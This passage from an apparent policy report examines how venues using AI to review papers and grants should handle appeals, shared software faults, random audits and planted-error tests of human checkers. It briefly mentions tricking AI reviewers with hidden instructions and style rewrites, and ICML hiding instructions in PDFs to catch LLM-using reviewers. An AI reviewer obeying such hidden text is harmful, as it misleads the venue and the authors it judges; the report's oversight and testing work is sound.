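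The *American Political Science Review* handles appeals with a sensible compromise. Its ethics editor screens the appeal, unless that editor handled the paper, in which case someone else on the ethics committee does. The original editor then responds, and if that editor agrees with the appeal, at least two editors must agree on the next step. The process is weakest when the original editor is unwilling to reconsider. For complaints generally, Browman (2018), writing for COPE, says that journals should avoid even perceived conflicts of interest, and that some cases may need an independent committee or another outside party.

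However, a different editor is not necessarily more accurate. CMAJ's results varied with the person who decided the appeal, so a journal that sends each appeal to a new editor may replace one person's bias with another's. Requiring two editors to agree would also help with this, but would take more work.

### Delay and cost

Springer Nature and Taylor & Francis give new submissions priority over appeals. This is hard on an author with a good case, but new submissions have not yet received a decision. SFS similarly defends its appeal fee by saying that an appeal requires a more thorough review than an ordinary submission and puts a heavy strain on the editors.

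Waiting is worse for authors if they can't try another journal in the meantime. JMIR Publications treats a paper as under review until it has settled the appeal, so the author may not submit it elsewhere. Most authors probably have a better chance of publication at another journal. In Chen and colleagues' sample, 59.3% of the rejected physics papers eventually appeared somewhere, compared with 9.4% of the papers whose authors appealed to CMAJ. The fields and journals differ too much for an exact comparison, but the gap is large. Taylor & Francis also strongly advises rejected authors to submit elsewhere.

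Generous appeal rights also take time from other authors' papers. A committee of physicists reviewed *Physical Review Letters* when each of its editors was handling about 980 manuscripts a year. In *Physical Review Letters Evaluation Committee Report*, Cornell, Cowley and colleagues (2004) read the files on 50 papers and concluded that repeated reviews and appeals made weak papers slow to reject. They wanted editors to reject more papers without sending them to reviewers, perhaps 20–25% of submissions. That would have saved reviewers' time, but rejected authors would have had no reports in which to point out mistakes.

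## Which appeal rules transfer to AI evaluations and which must change

Conventional appeal rules assume that a person wrote the disputed review, that this person's opinion deserves some deference, and that a mistake affects only one paper. Any of these assumptions can be false for an AI evaluation. Venues can keep most of their existing procedures, but they need new rules about whose judgement counts and which other papers a correction should apply to.

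### The few channels that exist

Li (2026), in *AI Disclosure Without Protection*, read 15 policy documents from ten organisations, including Elsevier, Springer Nature, COPE, NeurIPS and ICLR, and checked them against the official websites in April 2026. None of the ten had an appeal or complaint channel specific to AI. Li was studying authors who declare that they used AI to write a paper, as the rules require, and suspect that a reviewer marked them down for it, rather than disputes about AI reviews. The study covers only public documents and does not include AAAI. But Li looked for any AI-specific appeal mechanism, so a channel for disputes about AI reviews would probably have turned up.

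Several of the ten already have general appeal procedures, and Li proposes extending these to cover AI. Extending them to AI evaluations also seems right.

NeurIPS opened an AI-specific channel a few weeks later, but it was for contesting flags from an AI detector. Its 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a view, required people to write the text themselves. The detector, Pangram, splits a paper into windows of text and reports the percentage it classifies as AI-generated. NeurIPS (2026) rejected 178 submissions with no ordinary right of appeal, based on their scores and on evidence such as the authors' declarations. Another 123 submissions scored from 80% to just under 90%, and their authors had until 15 June to prove that they had followed the rule. They had to supply a version history and show that the AI edits had added no substantive content. The track's own team judged the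 evidence.

This is a poor model for disputes about quality. An author accused of a broken proof can point to the relevant page, but nothing in a paper proves who wrote it, and an author who kept overwriting one file may have no earlier drafts to show. NeurIPS argues that the research community should not bear the burden of telling responsible AI users from irresponsible ones. That is fair when the dispute is about how authors write, but authors can't keep records of what a venue's software did to their paper.

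A year earlier, NeurIPS had checked every desk rejection in this track in two independent passes and said it was considering a public appeals process. The 2026 channel is much narrower than a public appeals process.

The computer-vision conference ECCV classes LLM-generated reviews as "highly irresponsible" in its 2026 rules, and its program chairs may reject the offending reviewer's own papers. This rule covers complaints about reviewers, which are separate from appeals. PulseAugur's *ECCV 2026 opens paper decision appeals process* reports that rejected authors could also appeal over policy errors, clerical mistakes and significant misunderstandings, but it is weak evidence because it is an AI-written summary of a Reddit post. If it is accurate, those grounds would cover many AI misreadings without mentioning AI.

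### Grounds that carry over

The right to appeal factual errors transfers directly, because an author can disprove a false claim about a table in the same way whether the claim came from a person or an AI. *Review the Code, Not the Story* (2026) proposes starting peer review with a paper's code and allowing the same kind of appeal when an AI misreads software. The author would point to the file, setting or run log that shows the mistake. If the venue accepted the correction, the system would regenerate its evaluation and the venue would keep a log of the versions.

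Appeals usually have to show that an error mattered. NIH, for example, requires an error that could have substantially changed the outcome. This is harder to show when the criticism comes from an AI, because an author can prove that the criticism is false but can't find out how much it influenced the chair. Once an author has refuted a serious AI criticism that the chair had read, the venue should have to explain why it would still reject the paper without that criticism.

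Conflict-of-interest rules must change to cover the company that makes the model. The model itself has no rival laboratory or former students, and at AAAI-26 it received only the anonymous PDF, according to AAAI's *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025). But OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the AAAI-26 reviews, and OpenAI donated the credits that paid for them. The donation does not show that any review was slanted. Still, suppose a paper reports that GPT-5 does much worse than a competitor's model. A careful chair would not let an OpenAI employee review that paper, even without proof of bias. By the same standard, its author should be able to ask for an evaluation by another company's model, or by people alone.

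Bias that affects many papers is harder for an author to prove. AAAI answered a question about linguistic, geographic and topical bias by promising that senior committee members would inspect the AI reviews for problems, including "statements that indicate bias". Inspection can catch an offensive remark, but not a system that is slightly harsher on papers in awkward English, because no single review would look wrong. The pattern appears only across the reviews of hundreds of papers, which the author doesn't have.

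The author should therefore only have to give a plausible reason for suspicion, and the venue should run the test. For suspected language bias, the venue could polish the English without changing the science, then run the system ten times on each version. This suspicion would be plausible because Baumann and colleagues found that restyling a paper raises its AI scores.

NIH applicants can also argue that a panel lacked expertise. The equivalent argument against an AI evaluation is that the venue never tested the system on that kind of paper. Good results in one field don't guarantee good results in another, as the uneven mathematics flags in Zubeldia and colleagues' tests showed.

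The rule on matters of judgement must change most. Editors refuse appeals about novelty and importance because nobody can prove the answer and because a qualified person has already given an opinion. If only an AI has called the work incremental, there is no expert opinion to defer to. Mere disagreement with the reviewer should remain a reason to refuse an appeal only if a qualified person read the paper and reached the disputed judgement.

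### Grounds that conventional rules lack

An AI system may have evaluated a faulty copy of the paper, such as an old version, a file without its supplement, or one with a garbled equation. *Review the Code, Not the Story* adds that a system may fail to build the right environment for running an author's code. The system might then report that the code doesn't work, when the venue's computer only lacked a library. If the appeal succeeds, the venue should discard every criticism that depends on the faulty input, and the whole evaluation if the system read the wrong file.

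Another new ground for appeal is that the system used the wrong rubric or model version. For example, a funder might score an early-career applicant with the rubric for senior researchers. Scores in a ranked competition have to be comparable, so the applicant should get a new evaluation under the right rubric. The new score may be no better, so the error alone doesn't justify reversing the decision.

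An AI may also make a judgement outside its permitted task. AISTATS limits its 2027 AI reviews to factual correctness. If an AI review calls a paper incremental, the author should be able to have the remark removed even if it is true. Bhargava and colleagues want journals to confine AI to tasks where they can specify the criteria and validate the output, partly to prevent "scope creep" into value judgements. Authors can appeal on this ground only if the venue publishes the AI's permitted task.

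Finally, an author may object that no person really examined the case. The author can't prove this, because the venue has the reading log, so the author should only have to ask. The venue should then state whether a named person checked the evaluation's decisive claim against the paper. It is not enough to reply that a human made the final decision. If nobody checked the claim, a person should read the paper without requiring the author to show first that the AI was wrong.

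Some procedural rules need changing too:

| Conventional rule | Rule for an AI evaluation |
|---|---|
| The deadline runs from the decision | It runs from the day the author has the decision, the AI evaluation and the text that the system read |
| Authors can't appeal desk rejections (some journals) | They can if an AI flag or score contributed, because perhaps no person read the paper |
| The author must prove the error | The author points to the error, and the venue investigates with its own records |
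| One appeal, after which the outcome is final | The same, unless the venue later discovers a fault that affected the paper |

### Who should hear the appeal

Running the same model again is the cheapest way to respond to an appeal, but it does not provide an independent opinion, because whatever caused a false criticism the first time will often cause it again.

A second opinion on a contested criticism is useful only if it upholds true and false criticisms at different rates. As an invented example, suppose half of all contested criticisms are false, and a rerun repeats 90% of the true ones and 80% of the false ones. When the rerun repeats a criticism, the chance that it is false falls only from 50% to 47%. If a human expert instead upholds 90% of the true criticisms and 10% of the false ones, the chance that an upheld criticism is false falls to 10%.

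A model from another company should do better than a rerun of the same model, though perhaps not by much. Baumann and colleagues describe a "hivemind effect", in which AI reviewers agree too much, both on the same paper and across papers. A different model will also repeat the mistake if it receives the same garbled text.

| Who reconsiders | Advantage | Weakness | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | Shows whether the criticism was a one-off slip | Repeats errors caused by the text, the instructions or its training | Finding the cause |
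| Different model | Cheap, and may not share the first model's mistake | Often has the same blind spots | Finding evidence for a person to check |
| Original editor | Knows the case | May have accepted the AI's claim without checking it | Obvious mistakes that the editor will admit |
| New editor | Has no earlier decision to defend | May not know the field | Wrong files, wrong versions, missing human examination |
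| New expert | Can judge proofs and the customs of a field | Scarce and slow | Scientific disputes, or judgements that only an AI has made |

Existing rules may send an AI-related appeal to the editor who relied on the AI. Under Springer Nature's *Appeals and Complaints*, complaints go first to the editor-in-chief or the handling editor, unless the complaint is about them. A complaint about software is not formally about an editor, so this exception may not apply. A venue should treat an editor's reliance on the software as a reason to have someone else hear the appeal. The people who built the AI system should explain its log to that person, but shouldn't decide the case.

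Some AI-assisted decisions involve no outside experts. According to PLOS, the journal *NEJM AI* offers a "Fast Track" in which it decides within a week, using only the editors' evaluation and two AI reviews. PLOS argues that peer review should include at least two human experts, who may be editors. If a Fast Track author appeals on a scientific point that the editors can't settle, the journal should ask an outside expert, which would delay only the disputed papers.

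### When a fresh review is needed

An appeal that checks only the procedure can miss the error. In the invented case of submission 4127, the converter garbled a root sign, so the AI review called the convergence proof invalid. The venue used the right file, prompt and model, and a chair made the decision. A funder that considers only whether it followed its procedure, as Horizon Europe does, might conclude that it had and uphold the rejection.

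Most appeals still don't need a full new review. Wang and colleagues distinguish such a review from a targeted check of one judgement, and a targeted check is enough if the dispute is about one claim and the decision also has sound human support. If a person has read the paper and found a serious flaw in the experiments, correcting an AI's mistake about a citation won't change the decision. The checker can also be wrong. Wang and colleagues point out that agreement between two evaluators gives a judgement more support but doesn't make it correct.

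A paper needs a fresh review if removing the false claim leaves no reason based on a human reading. It also needs one if the human reviewers copied the claim, or if tests show that the system is biased against this kind of paper, because removing a single sentence would not correct that bias.

Ordering fresh reviews too freely is arguably unfair to rejected authors who don't appeal. Peer reviewers often disagree, so a fresh review gives an appellant another chance at a favourable panel. A targeted check gives appellants less of this advantage.

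### One fault can affect many papers

A faulty converter can damage every paper with a similar equation, and a bad setting can affect a whole conference.

Before making its decisions, NeurIPS found that the window size used by the AI detector Pangram determined whether about 290 of 971 position papers scored at least 90%. With the default windows of about 250–350 words, 42.7% of the papers scored that high, compared with 12.7% with windows of about 100 words. NeurIPS chose the smaller windows to avoid overstating AI use, although they also made the detector miss more. Of ten papers that ChatGPT had written, the number scoring at least 90% fell from ten to seven. The appeal form asks authors about their own use of AI, but a successful challenge to the window size could have affected hundreds of decisions.

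Appeals will identify only a few of the papers harmed by a shared fault. At the *Canadian Medical Association Journal*'s appeal rate of 4.6%, a fault that wrongly rejected 100 papers would lead to about five appeals. If the venue corrected only those five, the other 95 papers would stay rejected because their authors hadn't noticed the fault or hadn't dared to complain.

A successful appeal should therefore trigger a search for other affected papers whenever they shared the cause of the error, such as the converter, prompt, rubric, model version, threshold or a misunderstanding of a field's customs. No search is necessary if the cause affected only one paper, such as a damaged upload.

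The search will find some papers where the fault made no difference. The venue should reopen a decision that nobody appealed if:

- the same fault produced a false or unauthorised statement about the paper, or a wrong score
- the decision cited that statement or score, or the person deciding had seen it and the venue can't show that the decision would stand without it
- the author still wants the venue to reconsider

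The last condition matters because the author may have submitted the paper elsewhere, and journals generally don't allow a paper to be under review in two places at once. Authors whose decisions stay closed should still hear about the fault, as they may be rewriting a sound proof because of it.

Correcting one decision can also remove the basis for another. In the NeurIPS position-paper track, a paper with a score of at least 80% lost its right of appeal if one of its authors had another paper desk-rejected. If NeurIPS reversed that rejection, it should reopen this paper's case as well.

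A venue should not, however, withdraw a paper's acceptance just because the software failed. If a garbled equation hid a real error from the AI, the venue should correct the error in the usual way. In a grant competition, the funder may already have spent the money, so it can set aside a small reserve for such cases or fund the applicant from the next round.

Venues already take action beyond the cases that prompted it. ICML 2026 removed the reviews that broke its ban on LLMs. Agarwal and colleagues report that if it had flagged more than half of a person's reviews, it deleted all of them, including the unflagged ones. A conference can stop trusting a converter in the same way.

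Existing procedures may keep information about a software fault from the people who could fix it. Springer Nature's *Appeals and Complaints* separates appeals against rejection from complaints about processes. The publisher passes feedback from process complaints to the people who can improve the procedure, whereas an appeal ends with a final decision for the author. Submission 4127's author would naturally file an appeal, so the faulty converter might stay in use. A successful appeal that reveals a software fault should also open a process complaint automatically.

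### Submission 4127, from appeal to remedy

The venue rejected submission 4127 on 10 September, and Chair C's decision cited only the supposedly invalid proof. The appeal could go like this:

1. On 14 September, the author quotes the criticism and writes that the root in equation 7 covers t + 1, as page 5 of the PDF shows. The author doesn't have to know why the AI got it wrong.
2. On 15 September, an assistant confirms that the appeal identifies a statement and points to evidence. The assistant doesn't judge whether it is right. The case goes to Officer D, who took no part in the decision and can follow a convergence proof.
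3. On 16 September, Officer D compares page 5 with the AI review. The step size does shrink to zero, so the criticism is false. This doesn't prove that the rest of the theorem is correct.
4. On 17 September, she traces the error to converter 1.8 and reports it to the people who run the system.
5. On 18 September, she asks whether the rejection can stand without the false criticism. It can't, because the decision gives no other reason.
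6. On 21 September, she strikes out the criticism and reopens the decision. A new chair receives the PDF and the human reviews but not the AI review. The author receives a short explanation of what went wrong.

If the new chair finds the paper good enough to continue, the right remedy is to send it to the next stage, where it would get more human reviews and the author could reply. Accepting it immediately would give the author more than the error took away. If the next stage has already finished, the conference could arrange late reviews or guarantee the paper full review the following year.

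Officer D now has to look for other damaged papers. Say converter 1.8 processed 5,000 papers. Another developer's converter processes them again, and a program finds 90 papers in which the two versions differ around a root sign. A person spends five minutes per paper comparing these equations with the PDFs and finds that converter 1.8 damaged 60 of the 90 papers.

Because the record links each criticism to its source, a program can find the 14 AI reviews that contain a criticism based on a damaged equation. The venue accepted five of the 14 papers and rejected nine. In five of the rejections, the chair cited the false criticism, so the venue offers to reopen them. In the other four, the chair had read the criticism but didn't cite it, and Officer D has to find out whether each decision would stand without it.

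At two hours for each of the nine rejected papers, the search takes about 26 hours of human work, not counting any new reviews. Without the links, someone would have to read all 60 AI reviews to find the affected ones.

### Capacity

Suppose a venue rejects 6,000 papers and each appeal takes two hours to check. If authors appeal 2% of the rejections, there are 120 cases, which take 240 hours. If they appeal 10%, there are 600 cases, which take 1,200 hours. To finish within two weeks, a conference would need three people working full time at the 2% rate and 15 at the 10% rate.

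A journal can spread the cases over a year, but its delays don't grow in proportion to the number of appeals. Bhargava and colleagues use a standard queueing formula for journal submissions, which also works for appeals that arrive at random times:

average response time = 1 / (cases the office can handle per year − cases that arrive per year)

An office that can handle 650 cases a year would take less than a day on average to answer each one if it received 120 a year, about a week if it received 600, and more than five weeks if it received 640. Bhargava and colleagues call this sudden deterioration a "capacity cliff". A burst of appeals after a publicised software fault could cause similar delays at a journal.

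Appeals can also cost more than the AI reviews. The AI reviews for AAAI-26 cost under $23,000 in total, which OpenAI covered with donated credits. At $50 an hour, 1,200 hours of appeal work would cost $60,000. A venue that introduces AI to save money should budget for appeals from the start.

However, shared faults make AI appeals easier to combine. If 20 authors complain about garbled equations, one officer can investigate the converter once and apply the finding to all 20 papers. Complaints about 20 different human reviewers would each need a separate investigation.

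### AI-written appeals and limits on appealing

A chatbot can draft a polite, detailed appeal in a minute, but a person may need two hours to check it. Bhargava and colleagues cite research in which LLMs increased the number of papers researchers produced by 23.7% to 89.3%, depending on the field and the author's background. Appeals are shorter and easier to write than papers, so their number could rise by more.

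Some of this increase would be welcome. Hardly any students or postdocs appealed at *Social Problems*, and a chatbot could help them write to an editor with more confidence. But it will also write a persuasive letter for an author who has no case. Venues can limit the number of appeals in several ways, but each shuts out some authors with good cases.

| Limit | Whom it excludes | Fairer version |
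|---|---|---|
| A fee | Authors without a grant or a wealthy employer | No fee for factual errors, and a refund if any other appeal succeeds |
| Approval by the author's institution | Independent researchers, and juniors whose institution won't support them | Agreement from the co-authors only |
| A very short deadline | Authors who need help with English or have heavy teaching duties | A short form, with more time to supply evidence |
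| One appeal per author | Authors with several papers affected by the same fault | One appeal per paper, with related appeals combined |
| A ban on AI-written appeals | Authors who rely on AI to write good English | A strict word limit for everyone |
| An AI that rejects weak appeals | Authors whose papers the AI has already misread | An AI that sorts appeals but can't close them |

A ban on AI-written appeals would also be awkward to enforce. The venue would need a detector, and authors would need a way to appeal the detector's mistakes.

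High fees are hard to justify for simple checks. If the venue with 600 appeals charged $700 for each, as the Society for Financial Studies does, it would collect $420,000 for two-hour checks that cost $60,000 in total. It would also be charging authors for finding faults in its own software.

The best filter is a form that requires the disputed statement, the place in the paper or record that contradicts it, and an explanation of no more than 200 words. An assistant can then tell within minutes whether an appeal claiming a factual error identifies anything to check, and eloquent writers gain little advantage. Authors who object that no person examined their paper, or that the system is biased, need a separate box on the form because they have no specific passage to cite.

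## How to measure whether overrides and appeals correct errors

A venue can easily count how often people override AI evaluations and how often appeals succeed. But these counts leave out errors nobody noticed, so they don't show how well the venue corrects them overall.

### Why the obvious figures mislead

The override rate is the share of AI evaluations that a person sets aside. Suppose three editors each handle 100 AI evaluations:

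| Editor | Evaluations with a serious error | Evaluations overridden | Errors caught | Sound evaluations overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 20 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 20 | 20 | 4 | 16 |

A and B both override 2% of evaluations, but A caught every error and B missed 18. C looks the most vigilant because it has the highest override rate, but picking 20 evaluations at random would have worked just as well.

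*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software that AI systems write and test, suggests comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate. By its standard, someone who never overrides a machine known to make errors isn't reviewing it. The comparison works only with enough cases. If 2% of AI evaluations contain a serious error, an editor who handles 50 of them has a 36% chance of never encountering one.

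Reversal rates are just as ambiguous. If 40% of appeals succeed, the AI may be making many mistakes, or authors may be appealing only when they have proof. If 5% succeed, the AI may be accurate, or the officers may be reluctant to reverse a decision. The number of appeals doesn't help much either. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out that people may not know the procedure or may fear that complaining will count against them.

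The clearest real-world override figures come from the "la Caixa" Foundation. The news article *When AI rejects your grant proposal* reports that the foundation's algorithms flagged 122 of 714 proposals in one funding round. Two human reviewers rescued 46 of these, an override rate of 38%, and the foundation rejected the other 76. The rate shows that the reviewers did more than approve the AI's list, but not whether they rescued the right proposals.

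The foundation could check how many of the 46 rescued proposals won a grant. It funded 34 of the 638 proposals that reached outside review, so two or three of the rescued ones should have won if they were as good as the rest. Even then, there would be about an 8% chance that none won. To learn about the 76 rejected proposals, the foundation would have to send a similar group to outside reviewers in a future round without telling the reviewers about the flags. This would add about 12% to the reviewers' work. If the flagged proposals were as good as the others, about four would win a grant.

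### Random audits

A random audit finds errors that nobody reported. The venue picks decisions at random and has qualified people who took no part in them reassess the papers. In the following invented example, a rejection is wrongful if it depended on a mistake in the AI evaluation.

Suppose a venue makes 1,000 rejections informed by AI evaluations. Authors appeal 50 of them, and the venue reverses 20. It then audits 100 of the other 950 rejections and finds that 5 were wrongful.

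- If 5% of all 950 were wrongful, that makes about 48, including the 5 that the audit found.
- Adding the 20 reversals gives about 68 wrongful rejections in total.
- Appeals therefore caught 20 of about 68, or roughly 30%.

An audit of 100 cases is too small to give a precise answer. With 5 wrongful rejections in the sample, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 1.6% to 11.3%, or 16 to 107 of the 950. Appeals may have caught anywhere from 16% to 56% of the errors. The venue would have to audit about four times as many cases to halve the width of the confidence interval.

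If an audit of n cases finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After an audit of 300 cases with no errors, for example, the rate could be up to about 1%. ICLR rejected 8,408 papers after review in 2026, and 1% of those would be about 84 papers.

Auditors make mistakes too. Suppose only 2% of the 950 rejections were wrongful, but the auditors also flagged 3% of the sound rejections as wrongful. They would report about 5 wrongful rejections per 100, and most of those reports would be false. A second person should therefore check each reported case without knowing the first auditor's conclusion. The example also assumes that the venue was right about all 50 appeals, so the venue should audit some of those as well.

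A random audit is good for measuring errors but poor at correcting them, because reading 10% of the cases finds only about 10% of the errors. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) looks for a cheaper way to correct AI decisions in general. It measures the share of errors that escape:

share that escapes = expected number of errors that nobody audits / expected total number of errors

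The aim is to keep this share below a chosen limit with as few audits as possible, using the AI's confidence in each decision as a guide. If errors are concentrated among the AI's least confident decisions, auditing those first corrects far more errors per hour. But an AI can be confidently wrong, for example when it misreads an equation. A venue should spend some of its audit hours on low-confidence decisions and the rest on a random sample, which it needs for an unbiased estimate of the share.

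### Planting errors to test human checkers

An audit shows how often the whole process fails. A venue can test the human check separately by planting known errors in AI evaluations and counting how many of those errors people catch.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of programmers who supervised an AI agent, explains why other measures fall short. It distinguishes how careful people thought they were, what they visibly did to check the work, and whether they found and fixed a planted defect. Some tasks had an obvious defect, some a hidden one, and some none. Venues mostly have the first two kinds of information. AAAI-26 asked people whether the AI review had changed their evaluation, and a reading log would show who opened which file, but neither the answers nor the log would show whether anyone caught a mistake.

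A test for area chairs could work like this:

1. The venue takes AI reviews of papers from past years, and an expert checks every criticism in them.
2. It adds one false criticism to some of the reviews, such as a claim that the paper lacks a comparison that is in its results table. It leaves most of the reviews unchanged.
3. Chairs check the reviews in the time they would normally have.
4. The venue counts how many planted criticisms they override, and how many sound ones they override by mistake.

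Most reviews should have no planted errors, because chairs who find an error in every review will look harder than usual. For a similar reason, Zubeldia and colleagues spread their planted errors over several copies of each paper. The number of sound criticisms that chairs override also matters, because a chair who overrode everything would catch every planted error.

If chairs catch 20 of 40 planted criticisms, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate runs from about 34% to 66%. That sample is large enough to show that chairs catch some planted criticisms and miss many, but far too small to rank individual chairs.

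The errors a venue plants in AI reviews should vary. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on papers with planted errors, some of which could be detected only from the figures. A venue could similarly plant a criticism that only a figure refutes, so that a chair has to open the paper to catch it. It could also present a trivial weakness as fatal, or add undeserved praise.

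Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. Litvak acknowledges that nobody knows how the errors he planted in psychology papers compare with those in real papers. A venue can reduce this problem by reusing false criticisms from its own AI system that appeals have exposed.

#### Testing on live submissions

Chairs who know they are being tested will probably check more carefully than usual, so a venue may want to plant errors in the reviews of live submissions without telling the chairs which ones. But if a chair misses a planted error, the venue may reject a sound paper because of a false claim it invented. Removing the claim before the decision isn't enough, because a chair who has seen it may still be influenced by it (anchoring). Someone who never saw the claim would have to decide, which takes extra work.

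ICML 2026 set a precedent for planting material in live submissions by hiding instructions in every PDF to catch reviewers who used LLMs. The hidden text made no claim about the science, so it posed less risk to the papers' assessment. ICO's *Human review*, guidance from Britain's data-protection regulator, goes further and suggests "mystery shopping", in which an organisation gives its human reviewers deliberately misleading information. The guidance isn't about peer review, and a venue that followed it would have to protect the authors.

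A test that plants false criticisms should at least require participants' consent and ethics review. The NeurIPS 2026 and EMNLP 2026 experiments require authors to opt in and let reviewers decline, according to Baumann and colleagues. At AAAI-26, ethics boards at three universities reviewed even the survey, as Biswas and colleagues report.

Dummy submissions would be safer because no live submission would be at risk. With the authors' permission, a venue could put old papers in the queue and tell all chairs at the start of the season that a few of their papers may be tests. The chairs would spend some time on papers that don't need a decision, and some might recognise an old paper, so the venue should choose obscure ones.

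### When there is no correct answer

Nobody can plant an error in a judgement of importance, because there is no agreed answer to compare it with. A venue can still gather weaker evidence in a few ways.

One way to check for errors is to send some rejected papers to a second panel that sees neither the AI review nor the first decision. However, human panels often disagree with each other. Baumann and colleagues cite an experiment at NeurIPS 2021 which suggested that other reviewers would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. If a conference accepts a quarter of its papers and half of those would change, a second panel with the same acceptance rate would accept one in six of the rejected papers through ordinary disagreement, even if no AI were involved.

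The venue therefore needs a comparison group, which it could create by assigning AI reviews to a random half of its papers and sending rejected papers from both halves to second panels. If the sample was large enough and the panels accepted 17% of the papers rejected without an AI review and 25% of those rejected with one, the AI reviews would probably be making decisions worse. This test adds a lot of work for reviewers, since each rejected paper in it needs a second panel.

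Agreement rates are easier to measure. A venue can ask two experts separately whether each paper is important enough to accept, then count how often they agree. But two experts who each rejected 75% of papers at random would still agree 62.5% of the time. Experts can also agree because they share a prejudice against unusual work, or because both have read the same AI review.

Later outcomes, such as publication elsewhere or citations, take years to appear. Authors often improve a paper before they submit it again, so its later success doesn't prove that the first rejection was wrong. Citations are also a poor measure of reviewing. Baumann and colleagues mention a study that found no correlation between reviewers' scores and the later citations of accepted papers. A rejected grant proposal may have no later outcome, because the research never takes place without the money.

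A funder can at least find out which decisions the AI changed. Stanford's *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* describes a funder that ran its usual selection process, then showed AI reports to the main decision-makers before they finished the shortlist. The reports included points that the human reviewers had not flagged, and informed decisions on marginal proposals. A funder that recorded the shortlist before and after this step could ask a second panel to review only the proposals whose positions changed.

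### Results by field, language, region and seniority

An average can hide a group of authors whose errors nobody corrects. Suppose the 1,000 rejections in the audit example divide equally between senior and junior authors:

| | Senior authors | Junior authors |
|---|---|---|
| Rejections | 500 | 500 |
| Appeals | 40 | 10 |
| Reversals | 16 (40%) | 4 (40%) |
| Estimated wrongful rejections without an appeal | 9 | 39 |
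| Share of errors that appeals caught | 64% | 9% |

Appeals work fairly well for senior authors and hardly at all for junior ones. A venue that looked only at reversal rates would miss this and conclude that it treats both groups equally, because the rates are identical.

An audit of 100 cases would miss this difference between senior and junior authors. It would find about one wrongful rejection among the senior authors and four among the junior ones, a gap that chance could easily produce. The venue can combine several years of results or audit more cases from small groups. When it publishes the results, it should merge groups so small that readers could identify the authors.

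Language can affect even simple factual checks. In 2026, ICLR used software to check for invented references, and it wrongly flagged some real ones whose non-English titles had been translated by the citing authors. Authors who cite research in other languages presumably faced more of these false alarms, so a conference should compare flags and corrections for submissions with and without such references.

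A venue can test for bias about region or prestige by changing only the authors' affiliations on a paper. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* attributed some papers to highly ranked universities and others to fictitious small institutions. The same design would work for human checkers who can see the authors' names. If chairs catch a false criticism when a paper is attributed to a famous university but miss it when the paper is attributed to an unknown one, the override process favours authors who already have an advantage.

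### Tests before deployment

In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann and colleagues set three requirements for using an AI system in peer review at scale:

- **Resistance to manipulation.** The venue should try to trick the system, both with hidden instructions and with automatic rewriting that changes a paper's style but not its science. Such a rewrite costs about $0.25 per paper.
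- **Accuracy with an acceptable false-positive rate.** Baumann and colleagues cite rates of up to 35% for current error-detection tools. They consider this too high for tools that influence reviewers, though authors may still find them useful for checking their own drafts.
- **Transparency.** The venue should publish the system prompts, the model versions and how it uses the system.

They also want AI reviews to preserve the variety of human ones. A venue can start checking for this by counting stock phrases. Claude used "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 21.7% of papers, while the most common phrases in human reviews appeared for fewer than 1%.

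These are sensible demands, but publishing the prompts makes manipulation easier, so the people who test the system by trying to trick it should have the prompts too. Baumann and colleagues also don't specify an acceptable false-positive rate, which should depend on what happens after a paper is flagged. ICLR admits that its reference checker had a "significant false positive rate". That would be unacceptable if the checker rejected papers by itself, but at least three people looked at every paper with flagged references before the conference rejected any.

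All three requirements concern the AI system. Baumann and colleagues separately call for studies of whether reviewers catch AI errors or repeat them. Before deployment, venues should also test whether their chairs catch planted errors, because even an AI that makes few errors can do harm if nobody catches them.

NeurIPS published some tests of this kind for its AI detector for position papers. At its default settings, the detector gave none of 159 conference papers from before ChatGPT's release a score of 50% or more. That result alone is consistent with a false-alarm rate as high as about 1.9%, or 18 of the 971 position papers, although NeurIPS also cites audits that found a rate below 0.1%. NeurIPS then tried permitted uses of AI, such as proofreading, on ten passages, and the detector flagged none. For any one use, zero flags in ten passages is consistent with a rate of up to 26%. The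 risk to a whole paper was much lower, because NeurIPS rejected a paper only if the detector flagged many of its passages.

### What to publish each year

No venue seems to publish enough to show whether its corrections work. NeurIPS reported how many position papers it rejected without appeal and how many authors could appeal, but the results of those appeals don't seem to be public. ICLR let authors appeal rejections over invented references, but its account of the 2026 review process doesn't give the number of flags, appeals or reversals.

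An annual report could fit on one page. For the venue in the audit example, it might include these entries, some of them newly invented:

| Subject | Entry |
|---|---|
| Use of AI | One AI review per paper, 1,000 rejections informed by AI |
| Overrides | 80 partial and 12 full, 60 of them because of false claims |
| Appeals | 50 filed, 20 decisions reversed, 8 papers eventually accepted, median response time 9 days |
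| Random audit | 100 of 950 unappealed rejections, 5 wrongful, estimated total 48 (range 16 to 107) |
| Planted-error test | 20 of 40 false criticisms caught, 6 of 200 sound ones overridden |
| Shared faults | One converter error, 60 papers checked, 5 decisions reopened |
| System changes | New model on 1 July, new prompt on 3 August |

The report should give counts as well as percentages and include the breakdown by group. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* also suggests measuring whether people can use the appeal procedure, whether they are satisfied with the remedy, and how often the same problem returns. A short survey of rejected authors could ask whether they knew they could appeal.

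The ICO advises organisations to document their sampling method, sample size and acceptable error rate in their test plan. It also suggests switching to manual review if performance falls below an acceptable level. A venue should set that level before it sees the results, so that the results don't influence the choice.

A venue should not set a target for overrides or reversals. Chairs can meet an override target by striking out harmless remarks, and appeals officers can keep the reversal rate low by refusing good appeals. A random audit is harder to manipulate if someone outside the venue draws the sample and checks the results.
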